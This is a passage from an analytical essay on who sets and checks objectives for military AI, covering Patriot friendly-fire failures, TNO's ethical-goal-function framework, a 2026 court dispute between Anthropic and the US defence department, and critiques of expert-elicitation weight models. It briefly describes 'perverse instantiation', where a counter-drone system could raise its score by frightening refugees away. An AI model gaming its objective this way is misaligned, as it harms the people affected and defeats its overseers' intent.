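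Designers made mistakes here, and the untested assumption about operators resembles the self-confirming test described above. The overly broad missile criteria are a weaker example of an outdated objective, because the British board did not say that they were hard to change. The Army issued new versions of the software over the years, so somebody could presumably have narrowed the criteria.

People other than the engineers also seem to have known about the danger. In August 1993 the military tested Patriot and other air defences in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. According to UPI (2003), a 1996 National Research Council report called the results "disturbing" because the simulated friendly-fire losses were unacceptably high. The Defense Science Board added that the encrypted "friend or foe" system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that the problem never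 attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made its users confident. Hawley writes that the people who used the system and wrote its training went along with the developers' lack of urgency.

The Army did not fix its testing after the deaths. It trained a unit through the summer of 2006 to test a major software upgrade. The crews completed their training events but did not reach the required standard, and conditions like those behind the 2003 shootdowns still appeared far too often in the test. The planners rewrote many of the test events to match what the crews could do. Auditors call this a hollow test, because the organisers can report that it took place but learn little from it. Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to approve the upgrade and leave the repairs for later. The planners made the test easier to pass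 even though they worked for the Army, which had good reason to want a weapon that did not shoot down friendly aircraft.

Patriot is a single family of weapons, so it can't show how often such failures happen elsewhere. The 2003 software also used criteria that a person could read, which allowed the British board to conclude that they were too broad. Investigators may not find readable criteria in a classifier that has learned from examples.

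### Would experts have caught the faults?

The history of Patriot suggests that consulting experts is not enough, because the Army consulted them and still did not prevent the problem. Its assessments relied heavily on what Hawley calls user juries, in which evaluators gave questionnaires and interviews to a panel of recognised experts. Hawley explains that operators who are unfamiliar with a new function often "don't know what they don't know", so their opinion of the system may miss the most important thing about it. The early assessments also concentrated on controls, displays and symbols. An expert who answers questions about the size of a warning symbol hasn't validated the rule that makes it appear, so the failure of these panels is better evidence of how evaluators used them than of what officers could have contributed.

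The specialists in human performance did not do much better, and Hawley, an engineering psychologist, includes his own profession in the criticism. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 had both led to wide discussion of how people supervise automatic systems, but he found no mention of either event in the Patriot assessments.

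Engineers can also see problems that officers overlook. A commander may be satisfied to hear that a classifier is right 99.99% of the time, while an engineer who knows the number of flights can work out that it will produce several false alarms a month. Heijnen and colleagues therefore want a procedure that lets developers report when a requirement conflicts with what the technology can do. If a lawyer requires the gate guns to spare any driver who is trying to surrender, only someone who knows the cameras can tell her whether they would detect a raised hand behind a windscreen.

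Users with enough power can determine whether a system is adopted. Hawley describes an air traffic control system on which the US Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion before the project collapsed in the 1990s. Controllers were reluctant to accept the system, and operational tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. Their resistance may well have prevented accidents, but finding the problems before the system was built would have cost much less.

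Experts may also lose their independence. Heijnen and colleagues mention that participants in such a process may want to protect themselves from being co-opted by others. It can also be hard to separate engineers from military experts, as the membership of the Defense Science Board's Patriot task force shows. One co-chair was a retired Marine general and the other worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. Another member was a retired Army lieutenant general employed by General Dynamics, an arms manufacturer. The task force also heard a briefing on Patriot's performance from Raytheon, which makes it. Despite these ties, the task force criticised the software and the way the Army operated the system.

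Critics of Patriot often lacked the power to make anyone act. When an Army test exposed a fault in equipment or software, the programme manager had to plan a repair, and an independent evaluator followed its progress. But the evaluator judged that he had no authority to ask for a plan when the test exposed a fault in training. He could inform the commands responsible for training, but they did not have to reply.

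## Who should set the objectives, and who should check them?

Patriot's evaluator lacked the authority to act on what he found. In 2019, Elands and colleagues proposed giving each decision about a machine's objectives to an office that already has the power to make it. Their scheme follows the separation of powers in a democratic constitution, where a legislature sets rules, an executive acts under them and courts judge breaches.

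| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Writes the ethical goal function for all operations, including the laws of war, and keeps it up to date |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for one mission |
| Commander | Writes the mission goal function within those limits |
| Manufacturer | Builds a system that obeys the functions, and tests it before use |
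| Courts | Decide who must answer for unlawful acts, using evidence from the commander, the manufacturer and the system |

For the guns at the base gate, parliament would set out in general terms how much weight a bystander's life has relative to a soldier's. The government that sent the force would state the mission's purpose, perhaps keeping the local administration running, and might require a warning before the guns fire. The commander would write a function for this base that complied with all of these requirements. The manufacturer's engineers would choose none of these values. If the guns killed a commuter, a court would compare the functions with what the guns did to determine whose decision led to the death.

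The one exception is when parliament has supplied no ethical goal function. The commander may then write the ethical and legal parts himself, and parliament can evaluate his choices later. Every country would start in this position, because the first mission has to take place before any parliament has passed a function.

Elands and colleagues think moral pressure can make commanders and operators over-cautious, and they also expect the scheme to take that pressure off them. But caution is sometimes needed, as it was when the Patriot crew faced the Tornado.

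### Separating "what" from "how"

This division of labour works only if a system's goals (the "what"), which parliament writes, are separate from the software that works out how to achieve them (the "how"). *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* (Aliman, Kester and colleagues, 2019) sets out this separation by placing a system on two axes at right angles. One axis is its ability to solve problems, and the other is its ethical ability, based on values that people have encoded as numbers. A system's position on one axis is independent of its position on the other, so a superb planner may pursue dreadful goals. Different people can therefore be responsible for each axis.

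Planning software can implement this separation with distinct components. One predicts what each action would lead to, a second scores the results, and a third searches for the best plan. In the earlier air-defence example, raising the weight on civilian casualties would not require changing the prediction software.

Many learning systems have no such component to replace. *Orthogonality is expensive* accepts that the parts of a model-based planner can be swapped freely, but points out that current reinforcement-learning systems are often less modular. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The goal shapes all of its learned behaviour, so changing the goal generally means training it again. A legislature could still write the standard for that training, but it could not find the weight it had approved by inspecting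 the finished system.

### From separate offices to one team

By 2023, TNO had moved from separate offices towards a team. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven presented the new approach in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) at an international summit hosted by the Dutch government. Meaningful human control requires people to stay in control of the use of force and responsible for it, although states do not agree on a precise definition. Elands and colleagues take two conditions for it from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it, and every outcome must be traceable to at least one human being.

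TNO's method for meeting these conditions is the socio-technical feedback loop, or SOTEF loop. The 2019 article had mentioned such a loop in passing, as a way to keep the ethical goal function current. It now has four linked cycles:

- **Governance** produces the laws, policies and principles that apply to the system. It is the slowest cycle.
- **Design** divides the work between people and machine, and turns the relevant values into written requirements.
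- **Development** builds the system, trains the people who will use it, and tests both together.
- **Operation** adapts the system to a particular mission, puts it to use and reports what happened.

Each cycle sets limits for the faster cycles inside it and receives reports from them. For the gate guns, a weapon review might lead to requirements for the guard's display and for what the guns do when a part fails. Once the guns are in service, staff would record incidents and compare them with public values. A near miss might lead to better training, a new display, or a change in the ethical guidelines.

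Heijnen and colleagues also sort methods of control by how quickly they take effect. An ethical goal function is one of the slow methods, which people apply more than a day ahead. Only two of the methods they list work in under ten seconds: a remote operator taking over, and the system adjusting how much it does automatically. The guard has about ten seconds when a car is accelerating towards the gate, so people must have made most of the moral choices beforehand.

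The 2023 paper turns the loop into a procedure for a single system:

1. A formal body, probably the government, decides who sits on the team. Members may include lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, system engineers, AI developers and non-governmental organisations. All of them have a mandate to decide.
2. The team takes one system in one setting and assesses every risk of unintended harm.
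3. It states the mission's goals and the values at stake, and makes sure that the system's model of the world covers them.
4. It decides how to express those values. A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable weapon such as Goalkeeper, a gun that the Dutch navy uses for close-in defence. A complex and very fast situation may need a mathematical "harm model".
5. It tests, for instance in simulation, whether the system interprets the world correctly and keeps unintended harm below an agreed level across a large number of situations.
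6. If the team finds that people have meaningful control, it may declare the system fit for initial use on that mission. Otherwise it goes back and revises its earlier choices.
7. It repeats the assessment periodically while the system is in service.

Responsibility for this final check moved from the manufacturer in 2019 to the team in 2023. This is an improvement because a company with a product to sell no longer judges whether the product is good enough. The change also follows from the claim that engineers cannot do this work alone.

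A drawback of the change is that the same team now chooses the values and decides whether the system satisfies them. After spending a year agreeing on a harm model, its members may be reluctant to find that the model was wrong. The Army made its 2006 Patriot test easier even though it needed a reliable weapon. An outside examiner who had no part in writing the objectives would help.

The paper also gives no rule for resolving disagreements within the team. If everyone has a mandate to decide, perhaps each member can block the system, or perhaps the majority wins. A legislator on the team has much less authority than a legislature, since she is one member of parliament and nobody has voted on her choices. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven call stating the values an explicit responsibility of the legislator, yet their procedure gives the task to the whole team.

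### A commander, refugees and drones

The 2023 paper illustrates the method with an invented attack on a United Nations military compound in a country at civil war. Villagers are walking towards the compound to escape insurgents when radar picks up dozens of small drones armed with grenades, also heading there. If the defenders shoot down a drone above the villagers, its grenade may kill some of them. The people inside the compound are in less danger because it has armoured buildings.

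The commander launches a drone of her own to watch the scene, which lets her attack only those drones that are not above the refugees. Then her picture disappears. The automatic counter-drone system still receives data from the drone, but she cannot see where the refugees are. She has three options:

- Keep shooting without the picture, and risk killing refugees.
- Cease fire and let the drones reach the compound. The first refugees are about to arrive there, and they will have no immediate shelter.
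- Switch the system to fully automatic. Its designers built it not to attack drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

She chooses the third option and sends people to help the refugees find shelter. This works for a while, but then refugees report that the insurgents are gathering heavy vehicles, including rocket artillery, in the village. She has to decide whether to send her drone to look.

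This last decision is the hardest in the story. The automatic system relies on that drone to know where the refugees are, so if she sends it to the village, the system may no longer be able to spare them. A team that wrote its harm model for a drone attack might never have considered rocket artillery. According to the paper, the human operator must take over if the objective function and the world model do not cover the situation. But she would be taking over without a picture, which was why she switched to automatic.

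The scenario is a good case for setting the values in advance, because nobody could work out the relative importance of refugees, soldiers and buildings while grenades were falling. It is less persuasive as evidence that a function can make the decision, because the machine chooses which drones to shoot but the commander makes the more important choice of whether to use it at all. The story is also fictional, so it cannot show that a real team would have foreseen even the first part of it.

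### Can a parliament write the weights?

Parliaments do put numbers into law, such as tax rates and speed limits, and voters understand roughly what a speed limit of 50 means. A weight of 1.2 on civilian casualties can't be interpreted without the rest of the formula, and in the earlier example its meaning changed with the number of attacking drones.

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), part of the research behind the framework, Aliman and Kester describe ethical goal functions as a critical tool for society's control of intelligent systems. But they warn of a further difficulty, "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. For instance, a counter-drone system that counted only casualties near the compound could improve its score by frightening the refugees away.

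Kester also co-wrote *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* (2019), which attributes part of the danger to utility functions that score only outcomes. Such a function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after the action. The paper recommends Uₓ(s, a, s′), which also takes into account the starting state s, the action a, and the mental state of x, the person whose judgement the function represents. If a refugee dies, U(s′) scores the death the same whether a defender's shot or an insurgent's grenade caused it. The richer function can score the two deaths differently, which is closer to how most people judge them.

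The richer function needs far more information. With 20 kinds of situation, 10 actions and 20 results, there are 4,000 combinations to score, and people will score them differently. No parliament would vote on 4,000 numbers, so it would have to approve a method and let specialists apply it. The specialists would then make many of the decisions that the scheme had reserved for parliament.

The same paper acknowledges that nobody has yet specified how to combine ethical goal functions across a whole society. In the air-defence example, the system chose option A when the weight was below 1.2 and option B when it was above. Suppose three equally large parties want weights of 0.5, 1 and 3. The average is 1.5, which gives B. The median is 1, which gives A, and A would also win a majority vote between the two options. The danger to the town therefore depends on the rule for combining the parties'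 views, even when those views stay the same.

It is also unclear whether the function should record what people want or what they ought to want. In 2019 Aliman and colleagues wrote that it would ideally encode "what humans should want". In a later chapter, Aliman and Kester describe their framework for these functions, augmented utilitarianism, as descriptive, meaning that it draws on how people make moral decisions. If a survey found that voters value their own soldiers' lives far above those of foreign civilians, parliament would still have to decide whether to follow that preference, and humanitarian law would limit how far it could.

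A legislature could more realistically set limits and rank priorities in words, and require a ministry to report the weights it derives from them. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven describe current practice as combining rules of engagement with review by legal advisers. Reporting the weights would add to that practice without requiring members of parliament to have mathematical expertise.

### Publishing the function in wartime

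If a country publishes its ethical goal function, as the 2019 scheme envisages, the enemy can read it too. In the counter-drone scenario, an insurgent who knew that the system never attacked drones above people would fly his drones over the refugees, putting them in more danger than before. Heijnen and colleagues list an opponent's ability to anticipate predictable AI behaviour among the technology's unintended effects, but they do not discuss what it means for publishing the function.

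The laws of war are public too, and fighters already abuse them by hiding among civilians. But the laws forbid "excessive" harm, which is less precise than a numerical limit, so an enemy cannot tell exactly how much harm a particular commander will accept. An enemy who knew that a system rejected any option with more than 0.1 expected civilian casualties could work out how close to the crowd his drones had to fly.

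A country could publish the ethical goal function and keep the mission goal function secret. The 2019 article calls for publication of only the first. Publishing broad priorities while keeping the exact thresholds secret would help, but the public would then be inspecting the less important document, because the thresholds determine who is in danger, as the air-defence example showed. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could read both, but everyone else would have to trust it.

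### The commander who overrides the machine

The 2019 scheme holds a commander to account for overriding the machine, while the 2023 paper requires the operator to take over when the function does not cover the situation. A commander therefore has to judge in the middle of an attack, probably without anyone to tell her, whether the function covers her situation. If it does, she should leave the machine alone, and if it doesn't, she must intervene.

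It is reasonable to ask commanders to explain an override, because some officers would override a restrictive machine in order to fire, and a court should be able to identify them. But a commander risks more blame by intervening than by letting the machine continue. If she intervenes and people die, the records show a single decision under her name, whereas responsibility for deaths caused by letting the machine continue is spread over a parliament, a ministry, a manufacturer and her own earlier choice of weights. A frightened or ambitious officer will notice that it is safer for her not to intervene.

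A fairer rule would judge the commander by what she knew at the time, whether or not she intervened, as the law already does for proportionality. She would have to explain why she intervened or, if she had good reason to think the machine was wrong, why she did not. She would also need enough information to judge, which she lost at the critical moment in the scenario.

### What TNO's researchers admit

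Heijnen and colleagues are frank about the practical difficulties of their loop. Taking part requires time and money that some stakeholders may not have. A small charity may struggle to send anyone to meetings that a defence company's engineer can attend for a year. Stakeholders also risk being co-opted, meaning that others use their presence to make a decision look legitimate. The method relies on openness, harmony and willingness to cooperate, ideals that Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge are rarely realised in practice.

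People also find it hard to put their values into words, since they often judge right and wrong emotionally. Heijnen and colleagues suggest that short stories, simulations and virtual reality might help. They add that no method guarantees ethical behaviour over time, and that methods are still lacking for adapting a system to a particular mission, which is when a commander would set many of the weights.

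Perhaps the most serious gap is in the first step. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven note that no institutionalised body exists to assess whether a team adequately represents the people concerned. They expect the government would choose the members. A government that wanted a weapon quickly could then choose members who were likely to approve it, and every later step would still look proper. Existing review bodies examine weapons and policies, not whether a team is representative. TNO's researchers describe the approach as promising but still heavily under research, and neither publication reports a completed trial.

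### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, and the US defence department (renamed the Department of War in September 2025) tested who may set limits on a military system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

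US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The department had not treated the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

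That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, including those with other developers. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

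Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. In March the government issued formal designations under two statutes, which led to separate cases in California and Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
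| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly and had denied the company a proper chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had called the company a threat to national security a few days after proposing to treat it as essential to national security. But she wrote that no one disputed the department's right to choose its own AI supplier.

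The Washington court considered a different statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and said they did not dispute the conclusions in California. But they held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it failed to perform authorised tasks. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

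On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

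### Elected government or developer?

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but they don't elect Anthropic's managers. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The government's position also has a practical argument behind it, which is that a commander cannot plan around a tool if a company might forbid its use in her operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

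The department also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On that account, the limits prohibited nothing the department wanted to do, which could equally be a reason for Anthropic to drop them or for the department to accept them. The two sides still disagreed about who should decide, and the department's assurance covered only its present intentions, which a later secretary could change.

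Anthropic gave two kinds of reason, which deserve different treatment. The first was reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. He wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise. A developer should be able to give such a warning in almost any scheme, including TNO's, where developers report requirements that the technology cannot meet. Other people can also check the warning by testing the model. Judge Lin did not need to decide whether the warning was correct.

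The second reason was about values. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law was not written to address, and the company said that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values. He may well be right about the law, but filling a legal gap is normally a matter for the legislature, and Anthropic has no mandate to do it for the whole country. The executive has no mandate to write new law either, and "any lawful use" leaves the gap unfilled. Under the 2019 scheme, neither of the parties that negotiated this contract would have set the values.

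A company can still refuse to take part in something without claiming the right to decide it for everyone. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Thayer supports the government but accepts that a company may criticise it and decline its business. Judge Lin accepted that the department may buy elsewhere. All three would apparently let the company and the department stop doing business with each other. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell with conditions attached, and how severely the government may treat a supplier that insists on them.

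It is harder for a department and a supplier to part ways when there are few good suppliers. If every leading developer prohibited the same use, together they would have a veto over an elected government. On the other hand, if a government can compel a developer to supply a system for a use the developer considers unsafe, the developer's warning no longer protects anyone. The best time to settle such a disagreement is before deployment, when the department can test the claim about reliability and still choose another product. A supplier that changed the limits during an operation would have a much weaker case, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never tried to restrict particular operations in that way.

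The two versions of TNO's framework give developers different roles. In the 2019 version, engineers build a system that must follow a function written by others, so Hegseth could have cited the article to support his view that suppliers get no veto. In the 2023 version, the AI developer sits on the team with a mandate to decide, which might give it the veto that Hegseth refused to accept. TNO's researchers don't discuss this change, perhaps because they did not expect a developer to refuse.

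The dispute also shows how much separating "what" from "how" matters in practice. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that anyone could read and a negotiator could delete, whereas the Washington court was worried about restrictions that a developer trains into the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer of a language model trains it, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A defence department that buys from a more compliant company will still get a model whose training reflects that company's choices, and may have fewer written limits showing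 what those choices were.

The courts, which TNO relies on to hold everyone to the ethical goal function, ruled on the penalties but not on the limits. They were most cautious during the fighting. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that when the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during an active conflict. A court asked to suspend a faulty goal function during a war would have to consider civilian lives as well as a company's income, but it would face the same argument against judicial management.

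## How are experts' moral judgements turned into numbers?

Few officers or legislators with the authority to set a machine's objectives could say what numerical weight to give a civilian casualty relative to a stopped drone, but most can say which of two plans they find worse. Researchers therefore describe situations, ask people to compare the possible actions, and look for the weights that best reproduce the answers. This is a form of elicitation, which means drawing out people's values by a set procedure. A group at the University of Alabama in Huntsville has tried it twice for military decisions and published enough detail for others to check the results.

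### The Metric of Evil

The first attempt began with the US Army, which wanted software that could compare two courses of action and tell a commander which was the lesser evil. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the resulting model, the Metric of Evil. It defines evil as harm that someone intended or could have anticipated. It counts 27 kinds of consequence, from people killed or made homeless to cultural buildings destroyed and national promises broken, and adds them up:

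evil = sum over all consequences of (w × nᴰ × mᶠ)

Here n is the number of people or objects harmed, w is the weight of that kind of harm, and m indicates whether anyone intended or foresaw the harm. The exponent F controls how much intention matters, and D controls how much each additional harm matters. If D is 0.5, for instance, nᴰ is the square root of n, so four times as many deaths count twice as much.

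To find the weights, the researchers asked 35 experts to judge four historical cases, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the US war in Afghanistan. Twenty of the experts came from the Army, and the other fifteen were religious professionals and professors. Each read about two of the cases and rated whose actions had been more evil. The researchers then adjusted the weights until the model matched as many of these ratings as possible.

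The best match put 90% of the total weight on non-combatant deaths, 7% on captured or missing non-combatants and 3% on captured or missing enemies. The other 24 consequences, including major violations of international law, had a weight of zero. D was 0.5, so whether any non-combatants died mattered much more than how many died.

Four cases are far too few to separate 27 weights, so the results are not good evidence that experts care about almost nothing except civilian deaths. A war that kills many civilians usually also destroys their homes and hospitals, and the fitting can assign all the weight to the deaths. The questions were also odd. One asked whether the United States or the Taliban had acted more evilly in Afghanistan, so the Army's experts were judging a war that their own side was still fighting. Some participants, especially those trained in psychology or ethics, replaced the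 definition of evil with their own. Reed and Jones accept that they had too few cases and experts to support strong generalisations.

They also point out that the model only compares actions with each other. The less evil of two actions can still be wrong, so a commander choosing between two unlawful plans would get a recommendation for one of them.

### Four principles and six dilemmas

In their second attempt, the Alabama researchers stopped counting consequences and counted violated principles. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, call this the relative ethical violation (REV) model. It compares two courses of action, A and B, with one formula:

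V = sum over all principles of (v_B − v_A) × w

For each principle, v_A and v_B measure how much A and B violate it, and w is its weight. The model uses four principles, shown here with the weights the researchers found.

| Principle | What it requires | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian non-maleficence | Avoid harming civilians, above all intentionally | 1.00 |
| Necessity | Use force only if it is militarily necessary and peaceful attempts have failed | 0.65 |
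| Proportionality | Do not cause damage far in excess of what the aggressor caused | 0.25 |
| Prospect of success | Do not inflict harm for a lost cause | 0.00 |

The researchers chose the principles themselves before questioning any experts. They compared four sources: a philosopher's list of basic duties, a standard set of principles from medical ethics, a US guide to the law of armed conflict, and Catholic teaching on just war. They counted the two military sources double and kept every principle that scored at least four points out of six. They excluded the duty not to harm combatants, which scored two, so combatants' deaths enter the model only through the other principles.

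"Proportionality" here also differs from the legal rule, which compares civilian harm with military advantage. The weight of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence of how highly experts value the law.

Each of the six scenarios forces a choice between two principles, and together the scenarios cover every pair. The last column of the table compares the weights directly and gives the option with the smaller violation.

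| Scenario and historical basis | One option, and what it violates | The other option, and what it violates | Smaller violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental warfare (US submarines against Japan, 1945) | Stop a blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue it: necessity | Continue |
| Border encroachment (Kashmir) | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality | Air strike |
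| Stabilization (Afghanistan) | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Rural patrols: prospect of success | Patrols |
| The archipelago (sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality | Transport |
| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45) | Surrender: necessity | Counter-offensive: prospect of success | Counter-offensive |
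| Merchant ship crew (seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975) | Military recovery: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success | Negotiate |

The researchers also labelled each option with the principle it violated, and respondents never saw these labels. Some of the labels are doubtful. Surrender counts as a violation of necessity, although that principle restricts the use of force and surrender ends it. An officer might prefer the counter-offensive simply because armies train officers not to surrender, but in the fitting his answer would count as evidence that a prospect of success matters little. Reed and colleagues were puzzled that prospect of success received no weight, and left the explanation to future research.

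### The border scenario

The border scenario shows how the model works and what it leaves out. Two nuclear-armed countries, named after random colours to avoid bias, are skirmishing over a province. Troops from one of them, Purple, occupy a village and prevent the inhabitants from leaving. The respondent decides for the other country, Green, which has two plans that are certain to drive the troops out.

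A ground assault on the village would cause about 700 civilian and 65 military casualties. An air strike on a Purple base across the border would cause about 5,000 military casualties but no civilian ones, because Purple has evacuated the area. It would also damage or destroy ten historical landmarks and five facilities that supply civilians with essential utilities, and Purple would probably see it as a dangerous escalation.

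The assault violates civilian non-maleficence and scores 1.00. The air strike violates proportionality and scores 0.25, which makes it the smaller violation.

The decision rule in the article gives the opposite answer. It recommends A if V is below zero and B if V is above zero. With the assault as A and the air strike as B, V is 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, so the rule recommends the assault. The sign must be the wrong way round, since V is negative exactly when A is the worse violation. The error is probably only in the text, not in the software. If the software also contained it, the weights would mean the reverse of what they appear to mean, and harming civilians would be the violation that experts minded least. The published scores are consistent with either possibility.

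Even with the sign corrected, the model does not use the numbers in the scenario. An assault with seven civilian casualties would apparently score the same 1.00 as one with 700. The model also has no term for the risk of nuclear war. A respondent might choose the assault because she feared that the air strike would lead to a nuclear exchange and kill millions of civilians. The fitting would count her answer as a sign that she cared less about civilians.

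### Fitting the weights

The researchers contacted more than 1,000 people directly, and 141 completed the online survey. Based on how respondents classified themselves, 51 counted as military experts, 35 as humanities experts and 55 as neither. Any government civilian could join the military group, and the survey did not identify military lawyers. For each of the six scenarios, respondents judged one option clearly or somewhat preferable ethically, or judged neither preferable. They took an average of 17.5 minutes to answer all six.

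Software then searched for the weights that agreed best with the 86 experts:

1. It tried every combination of the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four weights, which makes 625 combinations.
2. For each combination, it split the experts at random into two halves, 300 times over. One half served as the standard, and the software measured how well the model, the other experts, the non-experts and a set of random answers agreed with it.
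3. It took the best combination and tried about 100 small random variations of it, with 1,000 splits each, until the improvements became negligible.

The measure of agreement was (matches − mismatches) ÷ (matches + mismatches). Two respondents matched on a scenario if they favoured the same option, however strongly, or if both answered "neither". The score runs from −1 to 1. The last column shows it as a percentage of matches, which is easier to read.

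| Who or what answered | Agreement with experts | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| REV model, fitted weights | −0.0650 | 46.8% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted | −0.2442 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.2455 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.2515 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.2589 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.2603 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.2727 | 36.4% |
| REV model, civilian principle only | −0.3783 | 31.1% |
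| REV model, equal weights | −0.6438 | 17.8% |

### Did the model outperform the experts?

Reed and colleagues correctly report that the fitted model agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with one another. A negative score means there were more mismatches than matches, but not necessarily that agreement was worse than chance. Two of the five possible answers favour one option, two favour the other and one is "neither". Someone answering at random would therefore match an expert who had picked a side only 40% of the time, for a score of −0.2. They would match an expert who answered "neither" even less often, which lowers the overall score expected by chance.

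By that standard the fitted model did clearly better than chance, while the experts hardly did. Two experts matched 37.4% of the time, against 36.4% for random answers. The researchers had designed the dilemmas to be hard, and the group split almost evenly, so this doesn't mean that the experts were guessing. Each may have had good reasons for their answers.

The table allows an estimate of how the expert answers split. With equal weights, the two violations in a scenario should cancel out, so the model would always output "neither". Its 17.8% agreement with the experts would then be the share of their answers that were "neither". The fitted weights are all different, so the fitted model always selects one of the two options. On average, then, about 47% of expert answers matched the fitted model's, 18% were "neither" and 35% favoured the opposite option.

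When opinion divides like this, anyone who always gives the most popular answer will agree with more people than a typical member of the group does. The model did well for the same reason, so the result is not evidence that it has better moral judgement than an officer. Choosing the answer with the most votes on each scenario would have done at least as well, without any weights.

The researchers also did not test whether the model could predict judgements it had not been fitted to. They fitted the weights on six scenarios and scored the model on the same six. They split the experts into random halves hundreds of times, but every expert's answers still influenced the choice of weights, so none were kept separate for testing. They could have left the border scenario out of the fitting and used it as a test. Experts who rank civilian harm above necessity in one scenario, and necessity above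 proportionality in another, should prefer the air strike in the border scenario, and their answers would have shown whether they did.

The significance tests have a similar weakness. According to the article, military experts agreed with the experts significantly better than non-experts did (37.7% against 37.1%, p < 0.001). The difference passes the test because the researchers treated 1,000 random splits of the same 86 people as 1,000 separate observations. More splits would make almost any difference look significant without adding any experts or dilemmas.

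### An order of priority, but no exchange rate

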